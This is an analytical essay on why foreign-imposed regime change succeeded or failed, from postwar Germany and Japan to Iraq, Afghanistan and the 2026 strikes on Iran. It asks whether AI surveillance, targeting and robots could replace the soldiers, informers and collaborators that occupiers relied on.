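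Iran gained much of the influence in Iraq that the United States had hoped to have. Several Shia parties that returned in 2003 had spent years in exile in Iran, and one of the most powerful, the Badr Organization, had begun there as a brigade under the Revolutionary Guard. Iran armed some of the militias that formed to fight Islamic State in 2014. A 2016 law made the militias part of Iraq's armed forces, on state salaries. The US Army's history of the war, published in 2019, concluded that Iran appeared to be the only victor. In January 2026 the main alliance of Shia parties nominated Nouri al-Maliki, a former prime minister with close ties to Tehran, to lead the government, and Trump threatened to end American help if he took office. But Iran does not control Iraq either, and in 2019 Iraqi protesters set fire to the Iranian consulate in Najaf.

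The United States started in Afghanistan with far fewer troops than it later had in Iraq, and the state it found was far weaker. A conference in Bonn chose an interim government without the Taliban in December 2001, and international peacekeepers stayed in and around Kabul until late 2003. According to Devpolicy's *Aid and state building* (2018), foreign donors spent 82 per cent of aid between 2002 and 2010 outside the government's budget, so Afghans saw foreign agencies and contractors provide much of what a government normally would. Dodge argues in *Intervention and Dreams of Exogenous Statebuilding* that the interveners applied one template to both Iraq and Afghanistan and left both with fierce but weak states. The Afghan state collapsed within weeks in the summer of 2021, as the last American troops were leaving.

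### The case for the country's condition

The statistics mostly support the view that a country's condition matters more. For *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes matched seventy cases of foreign-imposed regime change with similar countries that had none. On average, the targets became little more democratic than those countries and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies, in which free elections have become routine. Democratic interveners did no better than autocratic ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* presents the pair's results for policymakers.

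These averages combine very different operations. Interveners that only removed a leader were the least likely to promote democracy. The shah of Iran after 1953 and Augusto Pinochet in Chile after 1973 owed their power partly to American-backed coups, and both built dictatorships. Interveners that also created institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, did better, but only in countries that were already rich, homogeneous and experienced in representative government.

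A third group of cases, though apparently successful, provides little evidence about whether outsiders can create democracy. When the Allies drove the Germans out of France, Belgium and the Netherlands, democracy returned because those countries had been democracies until 1940.

Downes and Monten call it a paradox that the weak, poor states that are easiest to overthrow are also the least likely to become democratic. A rich, cohesive great power would be harder to overthrow but more likely to become democratic afterward. Their data can support this only loosely, because few of the seventy cases combined serious institution-building with a rich, homogeneous country. The best-known of those few date from 1945, as do most of the successes in Edelstein's study.

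"Wealth" here must mean skill and organisation, which survived the bombing, rather than money in hand. Japan's income per head in 1945 was half its 1939 level, and Germans were hungry in the winter of 1947. *America's Role in Nation-Building* points out that the basic political reforms were in place in both countries by 1947, before the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to rebuild Europe, had begun. In *Iraqi Intervention and Democracy*, Bellin compares a country that still has these skills and organisation to a firm whose plant has burned down, and Iraq to a firm starting from scratch.

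### The case for the occupier's effort

Dobbins and colleagues looked at many of the same facts and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the resources outsiders committed to seven countries (Germany, Japan, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan) with the results. They accept that development and homogeneity help, but argue that these don't decide the outcome, because Bosnia and Kosovo had ethnic hatreds at least as bitter as Afghanistan's and still made some progress towards democracy. They attribute the difference to effort. The United States and its allies put 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops per resident into Kosovo as into Afghanistan.

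They also found that larger forces suffered fewer losses. No American soldier died in combat after the fighting ended in Germany, Japan, Bosnia or Kosovo, while 43 died in Somalia and, by 2003, 30 in Afghanistan. They suggest that a large force discourages people from organising resistance.

Dobbins, a former American envoy to several of these countries, describes two approaches in *Guidelines for Nation Builders* (2010). An intervener can work within existing institutions, which he calls co-option, or dismantle the state and build a new one, which he calls deconstruction. Germany is his model for deconstruction, which provokes more resistance and so needs more people, money and time. He argues that interventions most often fail because the intervener seeks sweeping change but commits only enough resources for modest change. In his view, the Bush administration made this mistake in both Afghanistan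 and Iraq, and sent more troops only after an insurgency had formed.

The occupiers' effort does not explain much about Japan, the case that succeeded with the least money. In the first two years, Japan received less aid per resident than Haiti and about as much as Afghanistan, and the occupying force was smaller, relative to the population, than in Germany, Bosnia or Kosovo. Dobbins and colleagues attribute Japan's success to the cooperation of its existing authorities, its homogeneous population and the scale of its defeat, which are all facts about the country or the war.

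The comparison with Kosovo also exaggerates how much an occupier's effort matters, because Kosovo was an easier case and received more effort. NATO had intervened on behalf of the Albanian majority, which welcomed it, and a small territory in Europe needs fewer troops for dense coverage.

The later history of Afghanistan is a partial test. American forces there grew to about 100,000 by 2010, and the war went on for another 11 years. Brownlee's *Foreign-imposed Regime Change and the American War in Afghanistan* compares it with Germany, Japan, Iraq, Panama and Haiti. He argues that American influence depended on whether the new government could absorb elites from the old regime and on how strong the local opposition was. Both were unfavourable in Afghanistan, and he doubts that fighting harder or staying longer would have changed that. Dobbins could reply that an early effort would have prevented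 the enemy from organising. The dispute remains open because nobody can test what 100,000 troops would have achieved in 2002. But the strength of the opposition depends partly on the occupier, which strengthens it by dismissing the old elite, as Bremer did in Iraq.

In a statistical study of 41 democracies imposed by foreign states over about two centuries, the political scientists Andrew Enterline and J. Michael Greig found that a third failed within ten years. Three-quarters of the weak ones, which held elections but lacked the institutions to support them, failed within 30 years. Strong ones that lasted 20 or 30 years seemed to survive indefinitely. Imposed democracies were more likely to survive when the occupier put in more effort, by deploying large forces early and making clear that it was ready to stay for years. They were also more likely to survive in favourable circumstances, where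 the population was ethnically homogeneous and neighbouring states were democratic or at least kept out.

*Lessons in imposed democracy* (2007), a historian's blog post, objects that the study counts nineteenth-century Canada and New Zealand as imposed democracies, although both owed their self-government largely to their own politics. Including them makes imposition look more successful. The post also suggests that India, which the study names as the great exception, became a lasting democracy despite its divisions because it inherited courts and civil institutions from British rule. And a "strong" democracy may be strong because the country was already suited to democracy, in which case the study's finding about strength restates its finding about conditions.

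*Perfect Storms?* (Enterline and Greig 2008) studied 94 imposed systems, democratic or not, between 1816 and 1994. Unrest was more likely where democratic institutions were combined with a religiously or ethnically mixed population. It was also more likely where there were hostile neighbours, a colonial past, a military defeat before the new system began, or a continued presence by the imposing state. That presence may partly be a result of unrest, since occupiers stay where there is trouble. The finding about defeat is harder to dismiss, and it conflicts with what many people think, which is that defeat made Germany and Japan succeed.

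### One nation under two occupiers

Divided Germany is the closest case to an experiment on how far an occupier can choose a country's political and economic system. Until 1945 the two halves had shared a language, legal system, army and dictatorship, and they were defeated together. By the end of 1949 the western zones were a parliamentary democracy with a market economy, and the Soviet zone was a one-party state that was nationalising its industry. Wealth, homogeneity and experience of elections cannot explain the difference, because both halves had them.

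In September 1945 the Soviet authorities began confiscating all estates larger than 100 hectares. In April 1946 they forced the Social Democrats in their zone to merge with the much less popular Communists in a new Socialist Unity Party. Because all four powers ran Berlin, the Social Democrats survived there, and in the city election that October they won 48.7 per cent of the vote to the new party's 19.8 per cent. There was no second contest of that kind, and when East Germans voted for a parliament in October 1950, they had only a single list of candidates to approve. The official result was 99.7 per cent in favour.

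The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann have shown that before the war the future East Germany had more industrial workers, more Communist voters and fewer churchgoers than the future West. These differences might have made the communist system slightly easier to impose, but the Berlin result is good evidence that East Germans did not choose it.

The Soviet case also weakens the argument about money. Moscow dismantled factories and railway lines in its zone and took far more in reparations than it put in, yet it still got the system it wanted. It relied on force where the Western powers relied on aid and consent. When strikes and protests spread to hundreds of East German towns in June 1953, Soviet tanks put them down. Nearly three million people left for the West between 1949 and August 1961, when the East German government closed the border in Berlin.

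Downes and Monten would count a result like this as a failure because they measure democracy, but for Moscow it was a success that lasted forty years. The domestic conditions they identify are for establishing a democracy, and there is less reason to think an occupier needs them if it wants a dictatorship and is willing to stay. Korea was also divided, and it was poor and largely rural when Soviet and American troops arrived in 1945. Each occupier left behind a government of its own choosing, and the southern one was authoritarian for most of the next four decades.

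### Why West Germans accepted the new order

Few West Germans became convinced democrats in 1945. In American surveys over the following year, an average of 47 per cent of respondents said that Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out, and 55 per cent said so in August 1947. West Germans accepted the new institutions anyway, partly because defeat had removed every alternative.

In November 1918 Germany signed an armistice while its army was still on foreign soil. The troops marched home under their own officers, the Allies occupied only the Rhineland, and nationalists soon claimed that politicians at home had betrayed an undefeated army. The Weimar Republic was blamed. In 1945, by contrast, foreign troops held the whole country and the army was in prison camps, so nobody could plausibly say that Germany had not lost. Mathewson (2013), in *An Occupation with Democratization*, compares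 Germany after both wars with Japan and Korea and considers another factor, the international threat a new democracy faced.

Enterline and Greig's finding that defeat breeds instability is compatible with this if the kind of defeat matters, as 1918 suggests. Most defeats in the period they studied left a country humiliated but still able to fight. Goldstein, writing in the US Army journal *Parameters*, makes a similar argument about Afghanistan, where the United States fought a limited war that left the society able to resist. RAND's 2003 study also observed that order seems harder to keep after the faster, less bloody victories that military planners have sought since 1945.

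The second reason was a shared fear of the Soviet Union. By 1950, about eight million people driven from their homes by the Soviet advance or the expulsions that followed were living in West Germany. When the Soviets blockaded Berlin in 1948 and 1949, American and British aircraft supplied the western half of the city, which turned the occupiers into protectors. Edelstein puts this shared fear at the centre of his theory of occupation. But the state constitutions in the American zone date from 1946 and Japan's constitution from 1947, before the fear reached its height, so it probably did more to keep the new order in place than to create it.

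The threat from Iran divided Iraqis, whereas the Soviet threat had united West Germans. Many Sunni Arabs feared Iran above all, but several of the governing Shia parties were friendly to Iran, which had sheltered them. In West Germany, the Communists won only 5.7 per cent of the vote in the first national election, in August 1949.

### What a defeated great power would look like

A great-power rival would resemble Germany and Japan in some of these respects and Iraq in others:

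| Condition | West Germany, 1945 | Japan, 1945 | Iraq, 2003 | China, 2026 | Russia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial economy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Past elected governments | Yes, 1919–33 | Partly, 1920s | Limited, before 1958 | Almost none | Partly, 1990s |
| Deep ethnic or religious divisions | No | No | Yes | In some regions | In some regions |
| Complete defeat, army under victor's control | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
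| Shared fear of an outside power | Yes | Yes, by 1950 | No | Doubtful | Possible |

On the traits that Downes and Monten measured, China looks like a better candidate for imposed democracy than most past targets. It is richer than Germany or Japan was in 1945, and more than 90 per cent of its people are Han Chinese. But it has little experience of elected government, apart from a brief parliament after the elections of 1912 and 1913 and a wartime vote in 1947. Taiwan suggests that this need not rule out democracy, since it democratized in the 1980s and 1990s after decades of one-party rule. However, Taiwan's own rulers and opposition made that change, without an occupier.

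The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, while the Nazi party had about eight million, and it is present in every ministry, court, army unit and large company. If a victor purged its members, it would lose the people who run the country, as Bremer did in Iraq on a much smaller scale. Keeping them, as MacArthur kept Japan's civil servants, would leave the victor dependent on a network that the old system had trained and promoted. MacArthur could rely on them because the emperor told his subjects to cooperate, and China has no comparable figure outside the party.

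The way the war ended would probably make occupation harder for the victor. A nuclear-armed rival could respond to years of bombing with nuclear weapons, so the AI scenarios rely on a quick victory with little destruction. If RAND's observation holds, a country defeated this way would be harder to govern than the devastated Germany and Japan of 1945, and its people might not even agree that it had lost.

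If the victor dominated every other state, the defeated country would also have no third power to fear. Russians who had lost a war to the United States might still fear China, with which they share a border of more than 4,000 kilometres, and might accept American protection for that reason. But this would require an American lead large enough to defeat Russia without also ending the threat from China.

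## Whether AI could supply what past occupiers lacked

Few occupiers have met as little resistance as the Americans did in Germany and Japan after 1945. Most have run short of soldiers, information about who was attacking them, and local people willing to work for them. Writers who warn of AI-enabled coups expect AI to do the work of police, informers and clerks for rulers at home. If it could, a foreign occupier might also manage without such people. How much that would help depends on what soldiers, informers and local officials did for earlier occupiers.

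### Soldiers

The usual estimate of how many soldiers it takes to keep order in a troubled country goes back to James Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, reasoned that the number depends on how many residents there are and hardly at all on how many insurgents there are, because most of the force spends its time guarding villages, checking travellers and patrolling streets. He counted the police and soldiers in past operations and divided by the population:

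| Operation | Security forces per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|
| American Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 |
| Ordinary policing in the United States, 1993 | 2.3 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| British forces and police in Northern Ireland | about 20 |

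Quinlivan offered these cases as suggestive, but 20 per 1,000 soon became a fixed rule. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), he applied it himself in 2003, calculating that 25 million Iraqis would require 500,000 foreign troops. The American-led coalition kept fewer than 200,000 there.

For China's 1.4 billion people, the same ratio of 20 per 1,000 gives 28 million, more than the roughly 20 million people on active duty in all the world's armed forces. China's own government keeps order with about two million police, two million soldiers and half a million paramilitary police, or about three per 1,000. The difference is a rough measure of how many more personnel it takes to rule people who do not accept the ruler. Quinlivan concluded in 1995 that many countries were too big for outsiders to stabilise.

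Even the dense deployments depended on local people. In 1952, the security forces in Malaya had about 111,000 full-time members. About 71,000 of them were police and special constables, most of them recruited in Malaya. A victor that could not find such recruits would have to supply the whole force itself.

The rule has weak support. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) compares seven large statistical studies of insurgencies. They generally find that larger forces are associated with better results, but only one supports, without qualification, using troops per head of a country's whole population as a predictor. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who studied 171 campaigns since the First World War, found that troop density mattered within the areas where troops were operating, but found no threshold, at 20 per 1,000 or any other level, above which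 success became likely. The data are also unreliable. Of 36 wars that appear in five of the data sets, only 11 have the same winner recorded in all five.

According to an estimate prepared for the American military, the chance of success rises slowly with troop numbers, from 50 per cent with 16 troops per 1,000 residents to 75 per cent with 40. In China, those ratios would mean 22 million and 56 million troops.

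Robots could make it possible to occupy China with a force of 28 million. A human army must be much larger than the force it deploys, because units rotate. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of a force is away on six-month tours, each soldier gets a year at home between tours. On that cycle, keeping 28 million soldiers in China would take an army of 84 million. Robots need repairs and electricity but no home leave, and losing them does not turn voters against a war. At a hypothetical price of $20,000 each, 28 million would cost $560 billion, less than the United States spends on defence in a year.

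Armed machines already do some guard duty in occupied territory. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the Israeli army had mounted two remotely operated turrets above the al-Aroub refugee camp in the West Bank. The turrets fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and use AI to track targets, but a soldier decides when to shoot. They reduce the danger to soldiers more than the number of soldiers needed, since someone still has to watch the screen. A fully autonomous version would need AI that could tell a boy throwing a stone from one throwing a ball, and an army willing to let it fire without a soldier's approval.

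The war in Ukraine suggests limits to what drones can achieve alone. From 2024, Russian drone pilots on the east bank of the Dnipro hunted civilians in the city of Kherson, on the Ukrainian-held west bank. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that these attacks were crimes against humanity. Many residents fled, but the city kept its Ukrainian administration through 2025, because drones do not collect taxes or appoint a mayor. The case understates what drones could do after a complete victory, since Ukraine still had an army there with jammers and nets.

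### Information

Occupiers struggle to tell insurgents from civilians, because an insurgent who puts down a rifle looks like anyone else. Political scientists call this the identification problem. Neighbours often know who is fighting, and an occupier who can persuade them to say so can arrest a few people and leave everyone else alone. Residents keep quiet if they sympathise with the insurgents, fear revenge, or doubt that the occupier will still be there next year to protect them. Guessing makes the problem worse, because people whom soldiers punish at random have less to lose by joining the insurgents.

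*Small Wars, Big Data*, a 2018 book by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, treats civilians' tips as the key to wars against insurgents (reviewed in Griffiths 2019, *Lessons From the Long War*). In separate work, Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile phone coverage expanded, plausibly because people could inform from home without being seen talking to a soldier. If so, a fairly simple technology helped the occupier only because some Iraqis chose to use it that way.

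Other technologies appear to have left armies knowing less about the people they live among. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) examines 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Great powers defeated 81 per cent of the insurgencies they fought before the First World War but only 40 per cent afterwards, a decline Lyall and Wilson attribute to motor vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the countryside, often brutally, and in doing so learned the local languages, quarrels and loyalties. Modern armies import their fuel, spare parts and food, live on large bases and travel in vehicles, so their soldiers have little contact with local people. Lyall and Wilson call the resulting lack of local knowledge "information starvation".

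The study measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per motor vehicle in a state's forces. In wars after 1917, the expected probability of winning was 50 per cent lower for the most mechanised states than for the least mechanised, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 per cent. After 1945, states that used helicopters won four of 32 wars, while states that didn't won 41 of 103. The expected probability of winning was also 59 per cent lower for foreign occupiers than for governments fighting at home. Rising nationalism could also explain these results, but more mechanised armies did worse than less mechanised ones even within the same decade. Armies may have sent helicopters to wars they were already losing, which would make helicopters look less effective than they were.

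An occupying army of drones and robots would be the most mechanised force in history, so this evidence suggests it would do very badly. But Lyall and Wilson attribute mechanised armies' poor record to a lack of contact with residents, and until recently machines could not hold a conversation. A patrol robot that spoke the local dialect and remembered every previous conversation on the street would have more contact with residents than a nineteenth-century foraging party did. Residents might still not tell it the truth, since they would have the same reasons to keep quiet as before.

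Dell and Querubin's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* studies a case in which an army used great force with poor information. During the Vietnam War, the United States used a computer formula to rate the security of South Vietnamese hamlets, and used the ratings to help choose where to bomb. The formula rounded each score to a grade, so two hamlets with almost the same score could receive different grades and different amounts of bombing. Comparing such hamlets isolates the effect of the bombing, which increased the communists' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups.

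Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions. American commanders relied on overwhelming firepower in one region and tried harder to win over villagers in the other. Firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans. This comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding because the two regions may have differed in other ways. Dell and Querubin add that their results cannot show whether the gentler approach was better than staying out.

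AI targeting would be far more accurate than bombing by hamlet, but when insurgents are rare, even a small error rate can produce a list of mostly innocent people. Suppose a country of 25 million people has 25,000 insurgents, or one in every 1,000. A system that recognises 99 per cent of insurgents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 24,750 insurgents and about 250,000 innocent people, so about ten out of every eleven people on its list would be innocent. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 2,500 of them, and about nine out of ten people on the list would be insurgents. An occupier needs something like the second system, and building it requires already knowing who the insurgents are in a large sample of people.

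Israel's war in Gaza may be the clearest test so far. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and they sometimes spent 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' error rate is right, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people marked by mistake.

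#### What surveillance has done for rulers

The best evidence that AI surveillance works for a government comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. The unrest records came from a global database of events drawn from news reports, which lists 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020 (MIT News, *How AI-tocracy emerges*). Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

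To show that the purchases had caused the decline, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Protests are more common in good weather, which officials cannot control. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, good weather brought fewer additional protests than elsewhere. The firms that won the contracts later innovated more, for both private customers and the state, which is why the economists think AI and autocracy can strengthen each other.

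The finding has limits, even for China. A database built from news reports can record less unrest either because there was less or because journalists could report less of it. The protests were also mostly public gatherings, which cameras capture much better than someone quietly hiding a weapon or misfiling a document.

Most importantly, the cameras served a state that already had national identity records, police who spoke the language and officials in every neighbourhood. In Xinjiang, where the Chinese government came closest to treating its own citizens as an occupied people, AI increased the need for staff because it produced names faster than the existing police could deal with them. Leaked official documents show that in one week of June 2017 a regional data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps that the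 government called training centres. The researcher Adrian Zenz counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs over the preceding year in the region, which had about 25 million people. Robots might one day do that work too.

By 2011, according to The New York Times, American forces had stored fingerprints, faces and iris scans for 2.2 million Iraqis and 1.1 million Afghans, including about one in four Iraqi men and one in six Afghan men of fighting age. After 475 prisoners escaped from a jail in Kandahar that year, the records helped checkpoint guards and border police catch about 35 of them within days. The Taliban still won the war a decade later. Biometric records can confirm a man's identity at a checkpoint, but they do not show what he believes or which of his relatives is making bombs.

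*Automated Apartheid*, a 2023 report by Amnesty International, describes a more intensive system in the West Bank city of Hebron. About 800 Israeli settlers live there among some 33,000 Palestinians in an area under full Israeli control. Checkpoint cameras scan Palestinians' faces and compare them with a database. The software adds unrecognised people to the database without their consent and can advise soldiers to refuse them passage. The army says its operations are necessary for security and that it tries to limit the harm to daily life. Residents told Amnesty they had stopped visiting friends or protesting because of the cameras, which supports the finding from China that surveillance discourages open dissent.

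Hebron also has one of the highest concentrations of soldiers anywhere, so the case cannot show what the cameras would achieve without them. In Gaza, which the UN continued to regard as occupied after Israel withdrew its settlers and soldiers in 2005, the army relied more heavily on technology, surrounding the territory with cameras, radar and remotely controlled machine guns. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used cheap drones to knock out many of these, crossed the fence and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan of attack more than a year earlier and judged it too ambitious to be real.

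People had the information but misread it. An AI without their assumptions might have taken the plan seriously, and believers in AI's military value could fairly cite the case. But the AI might also have learned the same assumptions from its instructors, and an occupier that depended on machines would lose control of far more than a stretch of fence if someone disabled them.

### Collaboration

Occupiers have relied on local people to do most of the work. In 1942 Germany had fewer than 3,000 police in occupied France, while the French police numbered about 100,000. That July, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris, using a card index that French officials had compiled. Economists have since estimated that France handed over at least a third of its annual output to Germany from 1941 to 1943.

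Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) argues from cases like this that conquering a modern economy can be profitable. Besides Germany's occupations in both world wars, it examines the Japanese empire, Soviet economic relations with Eastern Europe, and the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, in the 1920s. Liberman concludes that a ruthless conqueror can repress opposition and compel a defeated society to collaborate, contrary to the usual view that nationalism makes modern countries unprofitable to exploit. People in a modern economy depend on wages, railways and ration cards, so whoever controls these has great power over them.

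The Ruhr is the most instructive case for AI because the occupiers there tried to replace the locals. When French and Belgian troops arrived in January 1923 to collect overdue reparations, German railwaymen, miners and officials refused to work for them. France brought in thousands of its own railwaymen, who ran the trains badly at first but well enough for the occupation to outlast the resistance. The German government paid the strikers with newly printed money until the currency collapsed, and it called off the resistance in September.

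The French occupation of the Ruhr made Germans deliver coal but could not make them accept a new state. In autumn 1923, French officers supported separatists who proclaimed a Rhenish Republic on Germany's western border. Local people attacked the separatists, an assassin shot one of their leaders in January 1924, and the republic fell apart within months. French troops left the Ruhr in 1925.

Liberman's findings therefore support the claim about obedience and extraction much better than the claim about institutions, though the Soviet empire shows that a conqueror willing to stay could achieve both. His cases may also date from a time when plunder was easier. A conqueror can have coal dug under guard, but a software company or chip designer depends on staff who can emigrate or work slowly, and on foreign suppliers who can stop delivering. This would matter less to a conqueror whose AI could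 write the software, but that conqueror would also have less reason to want the company.

#### The dispute over French resistance

Occupied France seemed to offer a way to test whether local partners reduce resistance or only do administrative work for the occupier. After the armistice of June 1940, Germany ran the north and the Atlantic coast, while a French government based in Vichy ran most of the south. German troops moved into the south in November 1942, but Vichy's officials kept more authority there than in the north.

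Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, treated the line between the zones as a natural experiment, arguing that communities just north and south of it had been alike before the war, so any later difference would come from who governed them. They found less resistance on the Vichy side and concluded that giving authority to local rulers had co-opted people who might otherwise have fought.

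Kocher and Monteiro replied in *Lines of Demarcation* that the Germans had drawn the line to suit themselves rather than at random, keeping important double-track railways on their own side. Because French saboteurs mostly attacked railways, the German side would have seen more sabotage whoever governed it. Their appendix compares the length of double track in each area with other possible explanations for sabotage, such as population, rough terrain, distance from Germany and how people had voted. Ferwerda and Miller answered an early version of this criticism in 2015 and stood by their result.

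Kocher and Monteiro have the stronger argument about the line, because armies choose such boundaries for military reasons and anyone who calls them random has to prove it. The French case therefore cannot establish whether devolution had an effect.

The two explanations lead to opposite expectations about AI. If local rulers calm resistance, an occupier that replaced them with machines would face more of it. If saboteurs attack wherever there are targets, an occupier could guard every kilometre of railway track with sensors and drones, and losing local partners might matter little.

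The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* describes a new database built from wartime record cards. An early finding is that both resistance and German repression were linked to the number of left- and right-wing extremists in a place. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that French nationalism did not automatically produce resistance. Many nationalists accepted the occupation or worked for it because of the state of the war and because they saw a chance to defeat their domestic opponents. An occupier that dealt with the country only through machines would give such people nothing to gain, and would lose their help.

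#### AI in place of local officials

Most of a local official's daily work is processing information: assessing taxes, issuing permits, scheduling trains, paying pensions. An AI that could read a country's laws and files and answer every resident in the right language could do much of this, and might do it more honestly than the officials Americans paid in Kabul. It would also be harder to intimidate. In June 2022 a car bomb killed Dmytro Savluchenko, an official in the administration that Russia had installed in Kherson. Attacks like this make it hard to recruit a successor, but destroying one copy of an AI would not deter other copies from doing the work.

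An occupier using AI would still depend partly on the country's records, which the defenders could destroy. In March 1943 Dutch resistance fighters set off explosives in Amsterdam's population registry to stop the Germans from using it to find people, and destroyed about 15 per cent of the cards. A government that expected defeat by an AI power could delete its records in minutes or fill them with false ones. China's surveillance network would be the most valuable thing a conqueror could capture, so it would be one of the first things the government destroyed. An attacker that had already taken control of the network, as the American system does by proxy in *AI 2027*, might keep it intact.

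An occupier also has to get physical work done, such as repairing power lines, treating the sick and clearing drains. If residents refuse to do it, the occupier needs robots that can work in old buildings and unfamiliar streets. In the Ruhr, France needed only to dig coal and move it. Running a city of ten million people without any local cooperation would be a much larger task, and no occupier has ever tried it.

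Officials also need standing with the public. When Japanese ministers and the emperor told people to obey the Americans, people listened. An AI administrator might earn some respect by being fast and fair, but everyone would know it belonged to the occupier. It would share the main handicap of an imposed leader and have none of a local leader's connections. Some residents might still prefer it to a corrupt human official. There is no good evidence either way, because no foreign power has yet governed a population through AI.

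### Whether a ruler without collaborators needs consent

Past occupiers lacked soldiers mainly because soldiers were expensive and voters grew tired of losing them. Clerks and interpreters were scarce for similar reasons. AI could relieve these shortages if it became as capable and obedient as its strongest advocates expect. It could also help occupiers gather information, since machines can monitor people on a scale no army can. But the best information has come from residents who chose to give it, and surveillance only partly replaces their cooperation. Legitimacy, which makes people pay taxes and obey courts when nobody is watching, depends entirely on consent.

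Rulers have wanted consent partly because it was easier to rule by consent than by force. That reason weakens as force becomes easier to use. In a 2021 article, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu found that Chinese counties that received a digital surveillance system arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods. Officials who could identify their opponents apparently saw less need to please everyone else.

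East Germany is a good test of how far this can go. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 170,000 to 190,000 informers in a population of about 16 million. Together they made up roughly 17 per 1,000 people, which is close to Quinlivan's densest cases even without counting the army and ordinary police. The Stasi knew a great deal about who opposed the government. But on 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of armed police and soldiers, who did not open fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

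The regime had enough personnel and information, but it lacked both people willing to shoot and support from Moscow for doing so. Machines that reliably followed orders to fire would have solved the first problem and perhaps the second. This is the strongest historical argument that AI could keep an unwanted government in power. Research on past occupations does not refute it, because all of those occupations relied on human beings.

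A victor with a decisive AI advantage could suppress a rival country, extract what it wanted, or keep a dictatorship in place. It could not use the same methods to create a democracy, because a democracy needs voters who are free to choose a government the victor dislikes. AI police would help an occupier organise an honest election and protect the polling stations, but they would not help it get the result it wanted. If the victor then used them to overrule the voters, the country would be under foreign rule despite holding elections. The hope that a decisive lead would spread democratic government therefore depends on voters freely choosing a government the victor accepts, which is the part of the task where AI helps least.

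If AI agents answering only to the victor replaced every local partner, collecting taxes, judging disputes and policing the streets, the problem of competing principals would disappear because there would be no local government. The result would be closer to annexation than to foreign-imposed regime change.

The victor would also have no obvious way to leave. The successful occupiers Edelstein studied went home, and the institutions they left behind worked because Germans and Japanese ran them. Institutions that only the victor's machines could run would stop working if the machines did, whether because the victor withdrew them, a later leader at home switched them off, or an enemy disabled them.

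## Iran and Venezuela in 2026: force without occupation

A state that doesn't occupy a country avoids an occupier's shortages of soldiers, informers and local officials. The United States tried this twice in the first two months of 2026, in Venezuela and then, with Israel, in Iran. At Quinlivan's ratio of 20 troops and police per 1,000 residents, controlling Iran's 90 million people would take about 1.8 million, more than the 1.3 million on active duty in the American armed forces. American forces instead bombed Iran from a distance, and they left Venezuela within hours. The United States hoped that Iranians would overthrow their government, while in Venezuela it worked with what remained of the old government. By December 2026 Iran's government was still defying the United States and Venezuela's was obeying it on oil and much else, but neither country had a new political system.

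### Iran: bombs and a call to revolt

Iran's government looked close to collapse when the war began. The currency had lost much of its value, and protests that started in late December 2025 had spread across the country. Security forces had killed thousands of people in January. Africanews (2026) judged that Iran had not appeared so vulnerable since Iraq invaded it in 1980, and reported that the United States and Israel hoped to replace its clerical rulers with a pro-Western government.

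Strikes on 28 February, the first day of the bombing, killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other senior figures, according to NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*. Trump then urged Iranians to take power. The plan depended on the security forces refusing to defend the state without its leader, and on the public taking over. About a week after Khamenei's death, his son Mojtaba succeeded him. The bombing lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April, and there was no uprising.

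### What AI contributed

American forces chose targets in Iran with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to sort intelligence and suggest what to strike. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. A large staff can check many targets at once, so each may have received more than 90 seconds of attention, but the pace still left little time to catch mistakes.

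One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the cause remains uncertain.

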